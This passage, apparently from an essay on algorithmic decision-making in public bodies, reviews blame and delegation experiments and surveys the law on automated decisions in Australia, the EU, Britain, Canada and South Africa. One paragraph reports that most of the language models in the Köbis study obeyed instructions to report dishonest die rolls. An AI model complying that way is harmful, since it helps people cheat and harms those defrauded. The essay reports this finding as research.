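| Wrong answer | Another person | +72.9 | +82.6 | 9.7 |
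| Wrong answer | A machine | +85.3 | +129.6 | 44.3 |

On average, people rewarded each other even for failure, so "punishment" here mostly meant a smaller reward. After a wrong answer, those who had delegated to a machine received 44 cents more than those who had done the work themselves. Of the four differences, only this one was statistically significant. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people.

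The evidence for that comparison is weaker than it sounds. The researchers tested each row of the table separately, but their conclusion depends on the difference between the last two rows, which is about 35 cents. Based on their figures, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five if people treated both kinds of delegation alike. Those who used the machine also did 32 cents better after a correct answer, so people may have approved a little more of using the machine, whatever the outcome.

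The participants did not try to exploit any such advantage. About 56 per cent delegated when they could use the machine and 46 per cent when they could use a person, a difference that chance could explain. Instead, people were more likely to delegate if they believed they had made many mistakes.

### An adviser who can take the blame

In a forecasting experiment by Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch (2023), reported in *Managerial advice-taking*, managers seem to have preferred a human scapegoat to a formula.

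The 143 managers, from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, imagined running a business that made walking aids. Each received a sales forecast from either a marketing expert or an AI system and could change it before deciding how much to produce. The researchers deliberately made the advice poor by generating it with a method unsuitable for rising sales. If a manager's final figure was out by more than 10 per cent, the board would question the manager's competence and demand a written justification of at least 200 characters. Some managers, however, would not have to write anything if they left the advice unchanged, however wrong the forecast turned out to be.

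The rules for shifting blame were the same whether the adviser was a human expert or an AI, but managers took advantage of them only with the human expert. With the expert, they changed the forecast by an average of 5.1 per cent when they could not shift the blame and 2.8 per cent when they could, and their average error rose from 17.0 to 18.4 per cent. With the AI, they changed the forecast by 5.2 per cent when they could not shift the blame and 6.0 per cent when they could, and their average error stayed at 17.0 per cent.

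Aschauer and colleagues suggest that managers doubted their superiors would accept that a machine was responsible. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin because only 23 managers had a human adviser they could blame, and the difference between the human and the AI fell just short of statistical significance.

Managers who felt comfortable interacting with the AI treated it more like a colleague. When they could shift the blame, they changed its forecast by 4.5 per cent, compared with 6.9 per cent among those who felt less comfortable. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) similarly found that people who saw a human-like mind in an AI were more likely to blame it for a moral wrong. A language model that chats politely, or an avatar in traditional dress such as Albania's Diella, may therefore be easier to blame than a points table. The German puzzle experiment could not test this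 because the researchers deliberately gave their algorithm no name, voice or face.

People may be reluctant to delegate an unpleasant task to an algorithm even when doing so would spare them blame. In *Blame the Machine?*, Maasland and Weißmüller (2022) asked 288 graduate students and young professionals in Germany whether they would let an algorithm choose which staff to promote or dismiss. Participants were somewhat more willing to delegate dismissals than promotions, but this depended on whether they had tested the algorithm and how much they trusted it. Overall, their dislike of algorithms outweighed their wish to avoid blame.

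These results are hard to reconcile with the officials in Eau Claire County, who liked COMPAS partly because they could use it to deflect blame. Experience may explain the difference. The officials had worked with their algorithm and could imagine how a bad release would look in the newspaper, whereas people in a laboratory spend half an hour with an algorithm and have no reason to think about later press coverage.

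### Asking a machine to cheat

Delegation may also change what people are willing to ask for. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which a person sees a die roll and is paid one US cent for each point they report. Over ten rolls, an honest player can expect 35 cents, and one who always reports a six gets 60.

The first experiment divided 597 Americans into four groups. One group reported the die rolls themselves, and the other three instructed a machine to report them. The second group wrote a rule for each number, such as "if the die shows 2, report 2". The third chose one of three sets of example data to train the machine, and the fourth set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

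| How the person reported | What counted as honest | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | Every report matches the roll | About 95% |
| Wrote rules for the machine | Every rule matches the roll | About 75% |
| Chose examples for the machine | The set in which reports match the rolls | About 50% |
| Set a goal for the machine | The dial at "maximize accuracy" | About 15% |

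The figures were very similar in a second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate. Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to what they call the "moral cost" of cheating. Most people want to think of themselves as honest, but someone who writes "if the die shows 2, report 6" can't pretend she didn't ask for a lie. Turning a dial towards profit gets much the same result without requiring her to spell out the lie.

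The 15 per cent figure somewhat exaggerates the contrast. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a person who set it at random would have counted as dishonest six times in seven. Someone who chose the middle setting might sincerely have thought she was balancing two legitimate aims. But the main pattern also held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the reported numbers instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest, so the scoring does not fully explain it.

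The same mechanism could operate in a public agency, although the officials in the earlier cases were not overreporting die rolls for small sums of money. An official who would never write "cancel the maintenance of the ceiling lifts" may feel comfortable telling a tool to be more aggressive. Because the tool converts that instruction into specific decisions, she does not have to imagine the nurse who can no longer lift a patient safely.

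People seem less tempted to cheat when they write instructions to a language model than when they set the dial. In a third experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words for both a human and a machine. About a quarter said they had asked for some cheating, close to the share among those who had written rules, but independent readers put the figure at 40 per cent. People asked for no more cheating from the machine than from the human. In a similar game about declaring income for tax, they asked for only slightly more, telling machines to declare 83 per cent of the income on average and humans 85 per cent. Having to put a request into words may discourage people from making a dishonest one, although a vague sentence can presumably hide dishonesty as well as a dial can.

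The larger difference was in how often the agents obeyed. About half of the human agents refused instructions to cheat on every roll, even though complying would have earned them more. Three of the four language models complied 98 per cent of the time, and the fourth 79 per cent. An explicit ban on cheating at the end of the instructions made the models much less likely to cheat, but a general reminder about honesty had little effect on the three newer ones. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so these percentages are a poor guide to how models from late 2026 would behave.

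The human refusals may matter more for public bodies, because an agency that replaces staff with software loses the people who might have objected to an instruction. Robodebt showed that staff do not always object, but some did warn that averaging was wrong, and a minister would not get that warning from a system that follows every instruction.

### Choosing an algorithm and disliking its decisions

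The experiments so far looked at people who delegate decisions or who judge those who do. In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) asked people affected by a decision which kind of decision-maker they would choose.

The 212 participants, nearly all students recruited through the University of Hamburg, first earned tokens by winning a coin toss (luck), counting zeros in a grid (effort) or solving a puzzle from an intelligence test (talent). They were then paired, and someone had to decide how to divide each pair's tokens. This was a small-scale contentious decision because it had no correct answer. One person may think that gains from luck should be shared but effort rewarded, and another that everything should be split equally.

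The participants could choose a person with no stake in the result or an algorithm based on a survey of 506 people. The algorithm worked like a weighted lottery. For example, 76 per cent of respondents thought a person who had earned 100 tokens through effort should keep them when the partner had earned none, and 22 per cent would have split them, so the algorithm chose each of these outcomes with the same probability as its share of responses.

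Participants chose the algorithm over the human about 64 per cent of the time. The researchers had expected it to appeal mainly to people who feared bias, so in some sessions they revealed which of two paintings each participant had preferred, a trivial difference that can make people favour their own group. Revealing this did not affect which option participants chose. People who had earned more than their partner through effort or talent were more likely to choose the human, perhaps hoping that a person would respect what they had earned.

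Yet participants were slightly happier with the decisions that humans made. They reacted worst to divisions that followed no recognisable principle of fairness, such as sharing one person's earnings from hard work while letting the other keep the winnings from a coin toss. About 13 per cent of the algorithm's decisions were inconsistent in this way, compared with 3 per cent of the human ones, because the algorithm drew a separate result for each type of income. Participants still preferred the human decisions after the researchers allowed for this difference. According to a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2022), people accepted decisions based on a principle of fairness even if they did not share it.

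Participants had to choose between one stranger and a program that drew on the views of several hundred people. Some may have chosen the program because they liked the idea of consulting many people, rather than because they wanted a machine to decide. A third option, in which a panel of people voted on each division, would have distinguished between these two reasons.

Still, the experiment shows why early support for an algorithm, such as Ofqual received in its consultation, is a poor guide to how people will react to its decisions. Before asking people whether they would accept a formula, a public body should show them its results for particular cases, including odd ones.

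### What a short story can show about a real official

Researchers assign the versions of a story at random, so they can be confident that any difference in the answers comes from what they changed. Real scandals don't allow this comparison, since nobody can rerun England's 2020 grading with teachers in place of the formula. But readers of a vignette spend only a few minutes on it and learn only what the researchers tell them. They don't hear a minister making excuses on the radio or have a child whose university place is at risk.

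Vignette studies also depend on careful readers. In their second study, Ozer and colleagues excluded about 60 per cent of participants for failing an attention check. This makes the results more reliable as a test of the story's details, but a voter who glances at a headline about a killer on probation may resemble the excluded participants.

The stakes were also small. A player who always reports a six can expect to gain 25 cents, and the managers could earn at most an extra 67 cents for an accurate forecast. An official who misuses an algorithm might save a budget or a career, but she also risks an inquiry. Larger stakes could make people more careful or more dishonest, and we can't tell which from these experiments. Köbis and colleagues note that behaviour in the die-roll game predicts real conduct such as fare-dodging, so the order of the four groups may well carry over to other settings.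 But there is no reason to expect the exact percentages to carry over, such as the 15 per cent of people who set a goal and were honest.

The forecasting study used experienced managers and the Dutch study of advice used civil servants, which helps a little. But most of the experiments used students or the general public, who may know how they react to a bad decision but not what it is like to sign one. The best next step would be a trial inside an agency. The agency could vary the wording of its refusal letters while keeping them truthful, for instance by naming the official in charge of the rule in half of them, and record whether people complain to that official, the caseworker or nobody.

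### Whom people blame and whom they should

None of these experiments can show who deserves blame, and some of the reactions they record are hard to defend. The Dutch participants held a city more responsible when it built its own algorithm and could explain it than when it bought a tool it couldn't inspect, although the city that built its own had, if anything, behaved more responsibly. An office that loses a form makes the same mistake whether the applicant is admirable or unpleasant, though the harm may be greater if she badly needed the money.

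Hindsight may also affect how readers rate the judge's decision. Every version of the story ends with a death, so readers know that probation turned out badly, while the judge knew only that the man might offend again. A fair assessment would depend on whether the risk was reasonable given what she knew. A survey could test how much hindsight matters by giving some readers the same story without the crash.

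Philosophers who follow Strawson give public reactions more weight because they think practices of blame help determine who is responsible. But even they would need more than a survey average. If people's answers change when a story includes who wrote the software, someone must still decide which answer reflects a practice worth keeping.

Blame is also only one part of responsibility. The Chinese participants who blamed the authorities less for an AI's error might still have wanted an explanation, a correction and any money owed, and an agency's duty to provide these doesn't shrink because people blame it less. Dutch citizens may hold a public body fully responsible for its algorithm, but that will not help a family it has wrongly accused of fraud unless somebody has the power to reopen the case.

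## The law on who counts as the decision-maker

A statute that lets a public body refuse someone money normally gives that power to a person, such as a minister or the head of a department. That person also has the duties that protect an applicant, for instance to hear her side and give reasons. Solicitors Journal's *AI and public law* explains that a court may regard a decision made by a computer as unlawful delegation unless the law permits computers to make it.

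Legislators and judges have responded in four ways. They treat the computer's decision as the office-holder's, restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, require a person to oversee the machine, or examine how an official relied on it. These approaches differ when applied to the freelance translator's case. Suppose a client paid her an old invoice of €1,800 in March, a machine-learning model put her chance of being ineligible at 70 per cent, and the agency refused her application. The software might have sent the refusal by itself, or an official might have glanced at the score, spent 20 seconds on the file and signed.

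### Treating the computer's decision as the office-holder's

Australian benefits law uses a deeming provision, a rule that requires courts to treat one thing as another. Services Australia refers its staff to section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, which lets the Secretary, the department's most senior official, arrange for computer programs to make decisions that count as the Secretary's own. Britain has a similar rule in section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998, *Use of computers*, which allows "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible" to make benefit decisions.

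If a deeming provision covered the translator's grant, she could appeal against either refusal, and the agency could not reply that only a program had turned her down. But the Secretary would not need to know anything about her file, and deeming by itself would not entitle her to an explanation. The British wording requires an officer to be responsible for the computer's operation, but keeping a system running is a much smaller duty than justifying the rule it applies. Deeming also does not make a bad method lawful, as Robodebt showed.

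### A letter that decided nothing

Where no deeming provision applies, an Australian court may find that a computer-generated letter contains no decision. In December 2014 a tax official typed some details into a template system, which produced a letter to a taxpayer named Pintarich. The letter said the tax office would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest. He paid, but the tax office later told him he still owed interest. The official had not decided to waive it and had not seen the letter before it went out.

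In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three Federal Court judges sided with the tax office. They held that a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it, and that nobody had reached the conclusion expressed in the tax office's letter. Justice Duncan Kerr dissented because he thought the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with technology, and that a public body should not be able to disown something it had sent out in the form of a decision.

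The majority was reasonably concerned that a clerk's keying error should not always cost taxpayers a large sum. But their ruling made Pintarich bear the cost of a mistake that only the tax office could have prevented. Suppose the translator's letter had awarded her the grant and she had spent the money on rent. On the majority's reasoning, the agency could tell her six months later that no official had made up his mind, so there had never been an award. Language models could make such disputes more common, because an official who types in three facts may get back a fluent letter containing a promise he never considered.

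The Robodebt royal commission called for general rules on automated decisions, and the Attorney-General is to lead work on them, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. A narrower change to the Privacy Act is due to take effect on 10 December 2026. Most federal agencies will then have to state in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions computer programs make, or substantially help to make, using personal information. The translator could learn from such a policy that software plays a part in decisions like hers, but not what it did in her case.

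### When a machine may not decide alone

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way, as refusing them a grant does. There are exceptions for consent, contracts, and decisions that a national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Public bodies mostly rely on the last exception. Dutch law, for example, lets agencies automate decisions that their public duties require, provided they do not use profiling, which means using personal data to analyse or predict things such as a person's finances or reliability. Dutch agencies can therefore still use computers to decide child benefit claims under written rules.

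Whether Article 22 applies depends largely on the word "solely". *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI), cites a non-binding passage in the regulation's preamble that explains the word as "without any human intervention". Read literally, this would put the translator's case outside Article 22 because the official spent 20 seconds on it. European data protection authorities reject that reading. Under their guidance, a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision.

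The EU's Court of Justice dealt with another way around the rule in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a loan applicant, and the lender then refused the loan. The agency argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise applicants would have no way to get the score explained, because the lender could not explain it and SCHUFA would not have to.

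LOTI describes automated decision-making as three stages, in which a system processes personal data, profiles the person and then reaches a decision. Under *SCHUFA*, the profile in effect counts as the decision when the last stage is close to a formality. This could help the translator a lot, because if officials nearly always refuse people with high scores, she can argue that the model made the decision even though an official signed the letter.

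She would still face some uncertainty. SCHUFA sold its scores to other companies, so a court would have to extend the ruling to an agency that both produces and uses a score. It is also unclear how much reliance on a score counts as "strongly". An official who agrees with the model 97 times in 100 may be copying it, or may have checked every file and found the model to be good. The agency could find out which by giving officials a few deliberately wrong scores and counting how many they notice, then correcting the rest before any letters go out.

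In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the same court considered what explanation people can demand. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible account of how the scoring company had actually used their data. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the competing interests.

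For the translator, such an explanation might be that without the €1,800 payment in March, her score would have been 20 per cent instead of 70. She would then know to send in the old invoice. A rule like this would also have helped Eric Loomis, because a judge could have examined how COMPAS weighed his record even if Loomis could not. But the explanation would not justify counting a late payment against the translator.

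### Britain's looser rule

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but later relaxed it. Since 5 February 2026, British public bodies have generally been free to let software make significant decisions alone if they provide the safeguards in the new Article 22C. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) lists these as the rights to receive information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits still apply to sensitive data such as health records, which matter in many disability claims.

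If software alone refused the translator in Britain, she could insist that a person review her case afterwards. That might be more useful to her than a ban on fully automated refusals, which the agency could satisfy by having an official quickly sign each one. But she would lose this and the other safeguards if an official was meaningfully involved in the decision, even if, as Huq notes, AI materially influenced the result. A 20-second signature should not count as meaningful involvement, but to argue this she would first have to find out how little time the official spent.

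British benefit offices already combine scores with human review. Counsel's *Good decision making* describes a scheme that gives every housing benefit recipient a risk score and sends councils lists of flagged claimants to review. If a council officer then stops someone's payments, Article 22C may not cover the claimant. *SCHUFA* is of limited help to the claimant, because British courts may consider EU rulings made after Brexit but do not have to follow them.

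### A person to watch the machine

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its results, disregard or reverse them, and stop the system. The design must also help that person stay alert to automation bias. The Act also requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. AI that public bodies use to judge eligibility for essential benefits counts as high-risk, and so does much of the AI used to examine visa applications.

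None of these duties applies yet. Most were due in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

When the duties apply, they will divide responsibility for the translator's refusal. The developer will answer for whether the official could have overruled the model, and the agency for whether it gave him the training and authority to do so. The translator will also have a right to an explanation of AI's part in the decision. But Article 14 does not expressly require the agency to test whether its overseers catch mistakes, and the evidence from bail courts is a reason not to assume that they do.

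The Act also leaves out some of the programs that have done the most harm. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so Robodebt's averaging would probably not count as AI. Article 22 has no such limit, because it covers any automated processing of personal data. But an agency that appoints an overseer to comply with the AI Act can then argue that its decisions are no longer solely automated and that Article 22 therefore does not apply.

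### What an official must find out first

English law also has an older rule, which applies to the official who made the decision. In 1976 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, heard a dispute between the education secretary and Tameside council. The previous council had agreed to replace its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, but a newly elected council decided to keep them. The education secretary doubted that the council could select pupils before the school year began, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, and ordered it to carry out the original plan.

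Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not established whether the council could run a reasonable selection without them. The council won. Public bodies have since had a duty to inquire, which lawyers call the *Tameside* duty.

Huq argued on 2 December 2026 that this duty should cover the reliability and suitability of an AI system when it materially influences a decision. On this view, the agency in the translator's case should have found out whether anyone had tested the model on people with irregular earnings. *AI in local decision making*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, warns that a council may struggle to defend its decision if it cannot explain where its key data inputs came from or how good they are.

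Under this approach, an official who signed a decision and says he made it himself can still expect a lawyer to ask what he knew about the score. A caseworker can't test a statistical model while handling cases, so in practice the duty would fall on the managers who bought it. They are much better placed to demand evidence from the supplier and to refuse to use the model without it.

The standard that courts apply makes it hard to challenge a decision on the ground that the authority had too little information. In a 2014 case about the reburial of Richard III, the High Court held that it would intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought that it had enough. Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that this test is strict enough and suggests closer review where AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq replies that the existing test can adapt, because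 the more an authority relies on a tool, the more a rational decision depends on information about that tool.

Craig's doubt seems justified for ordinary benefit claims. An agency with an accuracy report from its supplier could show that it had made some inquiry, and a judge would seldom conclude that no reasonable agency would have stopped there. The translator would also have to apply for judicial review, usually within three months and at her own expense. She might not even know that the agency had used a model.

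Huq is arguing about how courts should apply the duty, and they have not yet settled the point. The nearest precedent is an equality case, *Bridges* (2020), in which the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had broken its equality duty by failing to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer's wish to keep its data secret was no excuse, because the force could not delegate the duty. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* examines the equality duty and the *Tameside* duty as ways to challenge decisions that public bodies make without adequate data. Clearer rules may follow, because Local Government Lawyer reports that the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms to Parliament, has taken on a project about automated decisions in the public sector.

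### The price of a signature

The table compares the translator's two refusals, assuming that each law covers her grant.

| Law | The software refuses her alone | An official signs after 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Australian deeming provision | She can appeal against the Secretary's decision | She can appeal against the official's decision |
| EU Article 22 | Unlawful unless an exception applies | Outside Article 22 unless the review was a token gesture or the score was in effect the decision |
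| UK Article 22C | Lawful, with a right to human intervention | No such right if the official's involvement counts as meaningful |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | A breach if nobody is able to oversee the system | Compliant on paper if the official had the training, authority and means to disagree |
| *Tameside* duty | Unclear, because the duty assumes that a person decides | A court can examine what the authority knew about the model, but the standard is low |

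A nominal signature is most useful to an agency under Articles 22 and 22C, because applicants' special rights depend on the absence of a real human decision. It also takes little staff time. If an agency refuses 10,000 applications a month, signing each refusal in 20 seconds takes about 56 hours. Reviewing each one for 15 minutes would take 2,500 hours, or nearly 17 people working 150 hours a month. If nobody challenges the 20-second signatures, the agency avoids paying for those reviews and providing the safeguards.

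The applicant currently has to show that officials did not meaningfully review the model's advice, even though the agency holds nearly all the evidence. Requiring the agency to prove that they did would be fairer. The agency could record how long officials spend on each file, how often they disagree with the model and what information they have that the model lacks. It would need all three records, because a high rate of disagreement might only mean that officials overrule good advice.

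### Canada's visa system on paper and in practice

Canada tries to deal with many of these problems before a system goes into use. Its 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal agencies to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, as Das and colleagues explain in their study of the federal AI register. Officials answer questions about matters such as the system's effect on people's rights, its use of sensitive data and the role of humans. Their answers add up to a score that places the system on one of four impact levels, with stricter requirements at higher levels.

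The immigration department published an assessment of the model that sorts overseas applications for temporary visas by risk. The model can speed up routine approvals, but only an officer can refuse an application. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the published documents with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The documents emphasise transparency and procedural safeguards, but applicants could not work out from them how officers reached decisions. They compared their cases with other people's and developed their own theories about what the department wanted.

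The study also found that the documents set out a uniform procedure, but applicants' experience of it depended partly on their nationality and their place in the international system of visas and borders. The assessment failed to capture the harm done by long and uncertain waits, because a visa counts as an approval even if it arrives three weeks after the wedding the applicant wanted to attend.

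People who post about visas on Reddit may be more frustrated than other applicants, and some of their theories are probably wrong. The effect of the triage model is also hard to separate from that of other software. Since 2018 officers have used Chinook, an Excel-based tool that condenses files to speed up decisions. Immigration lawyers complained of generic refusals that seemed unconnected to the evidence. The department says that Chinook is not AI and does not make decisions.

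Canada's Federal Court took a similar view in *Haghshenas* (2023). A man who had been refused a work permit objected to the use of Chinook, but the judge found that an officer had made the decision, and reviewed whether it was reasonable without regard to whether AI had helped. This is sensible up to a point, since an unreasonable refusal is unlawful however the officer prepared it. But an officer's reasons reveal much less when they consist of standard phrases. The judge may also never learn that a condensed file left out a letter that would have changed the officer's mind.

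### South Africa's challenge to the rule itself

Courts can avoid the question of who made a decision by reviewing the rule behind it. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to adults under 60 who have little or no income. People must apply online. The social security agency then checks their details against government databases, such as those for tax and student aid, and asks banks how much money the applicants received. An applicant fails the bank check if deposits for the month exceed R624, a test that involves no learning or prediction.

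allAfrica's *Flawed SASSA Grant Algorithms Deepen Inequality and Violate Constitutional Rights* (2026) illustrates the problem with an unemployed person who collects relatives' contributions to an aunt's funeral. The money pays for the burial, but the check treats it as income. The regulations also barred new evidence on appeal, so the applicant had no opportunity to explain. A tribunal that sees only the original information will tend to confirm the original result. According to Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, the organisations that brought the case argued that the databases wrongly excluded people 33 per cent of the time and that 99 per cent of appeals failed.

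In *Institute for Economic Justice v Minister of Social Development*, Judge Leonard Twala (2025) declared both automated checks unconstitutional. Both sides had accepted that the databases were unreliable, and the agency had called the bank check a blunt instrument in its own reports. Twala defined income as money that a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, which would exclude the funeral contributions. He also ordered the agency to accept applications at its offices and to allow new evidence on appeal. He granted only part of what the organisations wanted, upholding the application form's questions about gifts and other money and leaving the amount of the grant to ministers.

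The budget especially troubled Twala. The government knew that about 18.3 million people qualified but had budgeted for 10.5 million, and he concluded that the checks were meant to keep numbers down. At R370 a month, paying everyone who qualified would cost about R81 billion a year, compared with R47 billion for 10.5 million people. Deciding how many of the poor to help is a contentious decision. A government that cannot afford to help them all can propose a tighter limit and defend it in public. If automated checks ration the money instead, each person refused appears to have failed a means test, and no minister has to explain why millions of eligible people go without.

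The department and the agency did not explain it in court either. Twala wrote that they had "totally abdicated their responsibility" by leaving the Treasury to answer much of the case. Under the statute, the minister of social development sets the policy and needs the finance minister's agreement only because the policy costs money.

The Treasury argued that no other method could prove people's means as reliably as the bank check, and that without it the grant would go to people who do not need it. This argument has some force, because some people do live on large but irregular payments. The organisations had proposed a narrower alternative that left room for a better automated check: the agency would ignore bank results only until it had fixed certain faults, such as counting transfers within a household twice. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social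 grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley likewise argues that automated decisions can be lawful but need monitoring.

Twala gave the government permission to appeal, and under South African law an appeal normally suspends the order. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, the Treasury warned that expanding the grant could cost up to R139 billion a year (Damons, 2026, *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*). One judge questioned whether people too poor to buy a cellphone should have to apply online. The court had not ruled by 25 November (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). About 8 million people were receiving the grant, and the government had paused its plan for a permanent replacement until the judgment.
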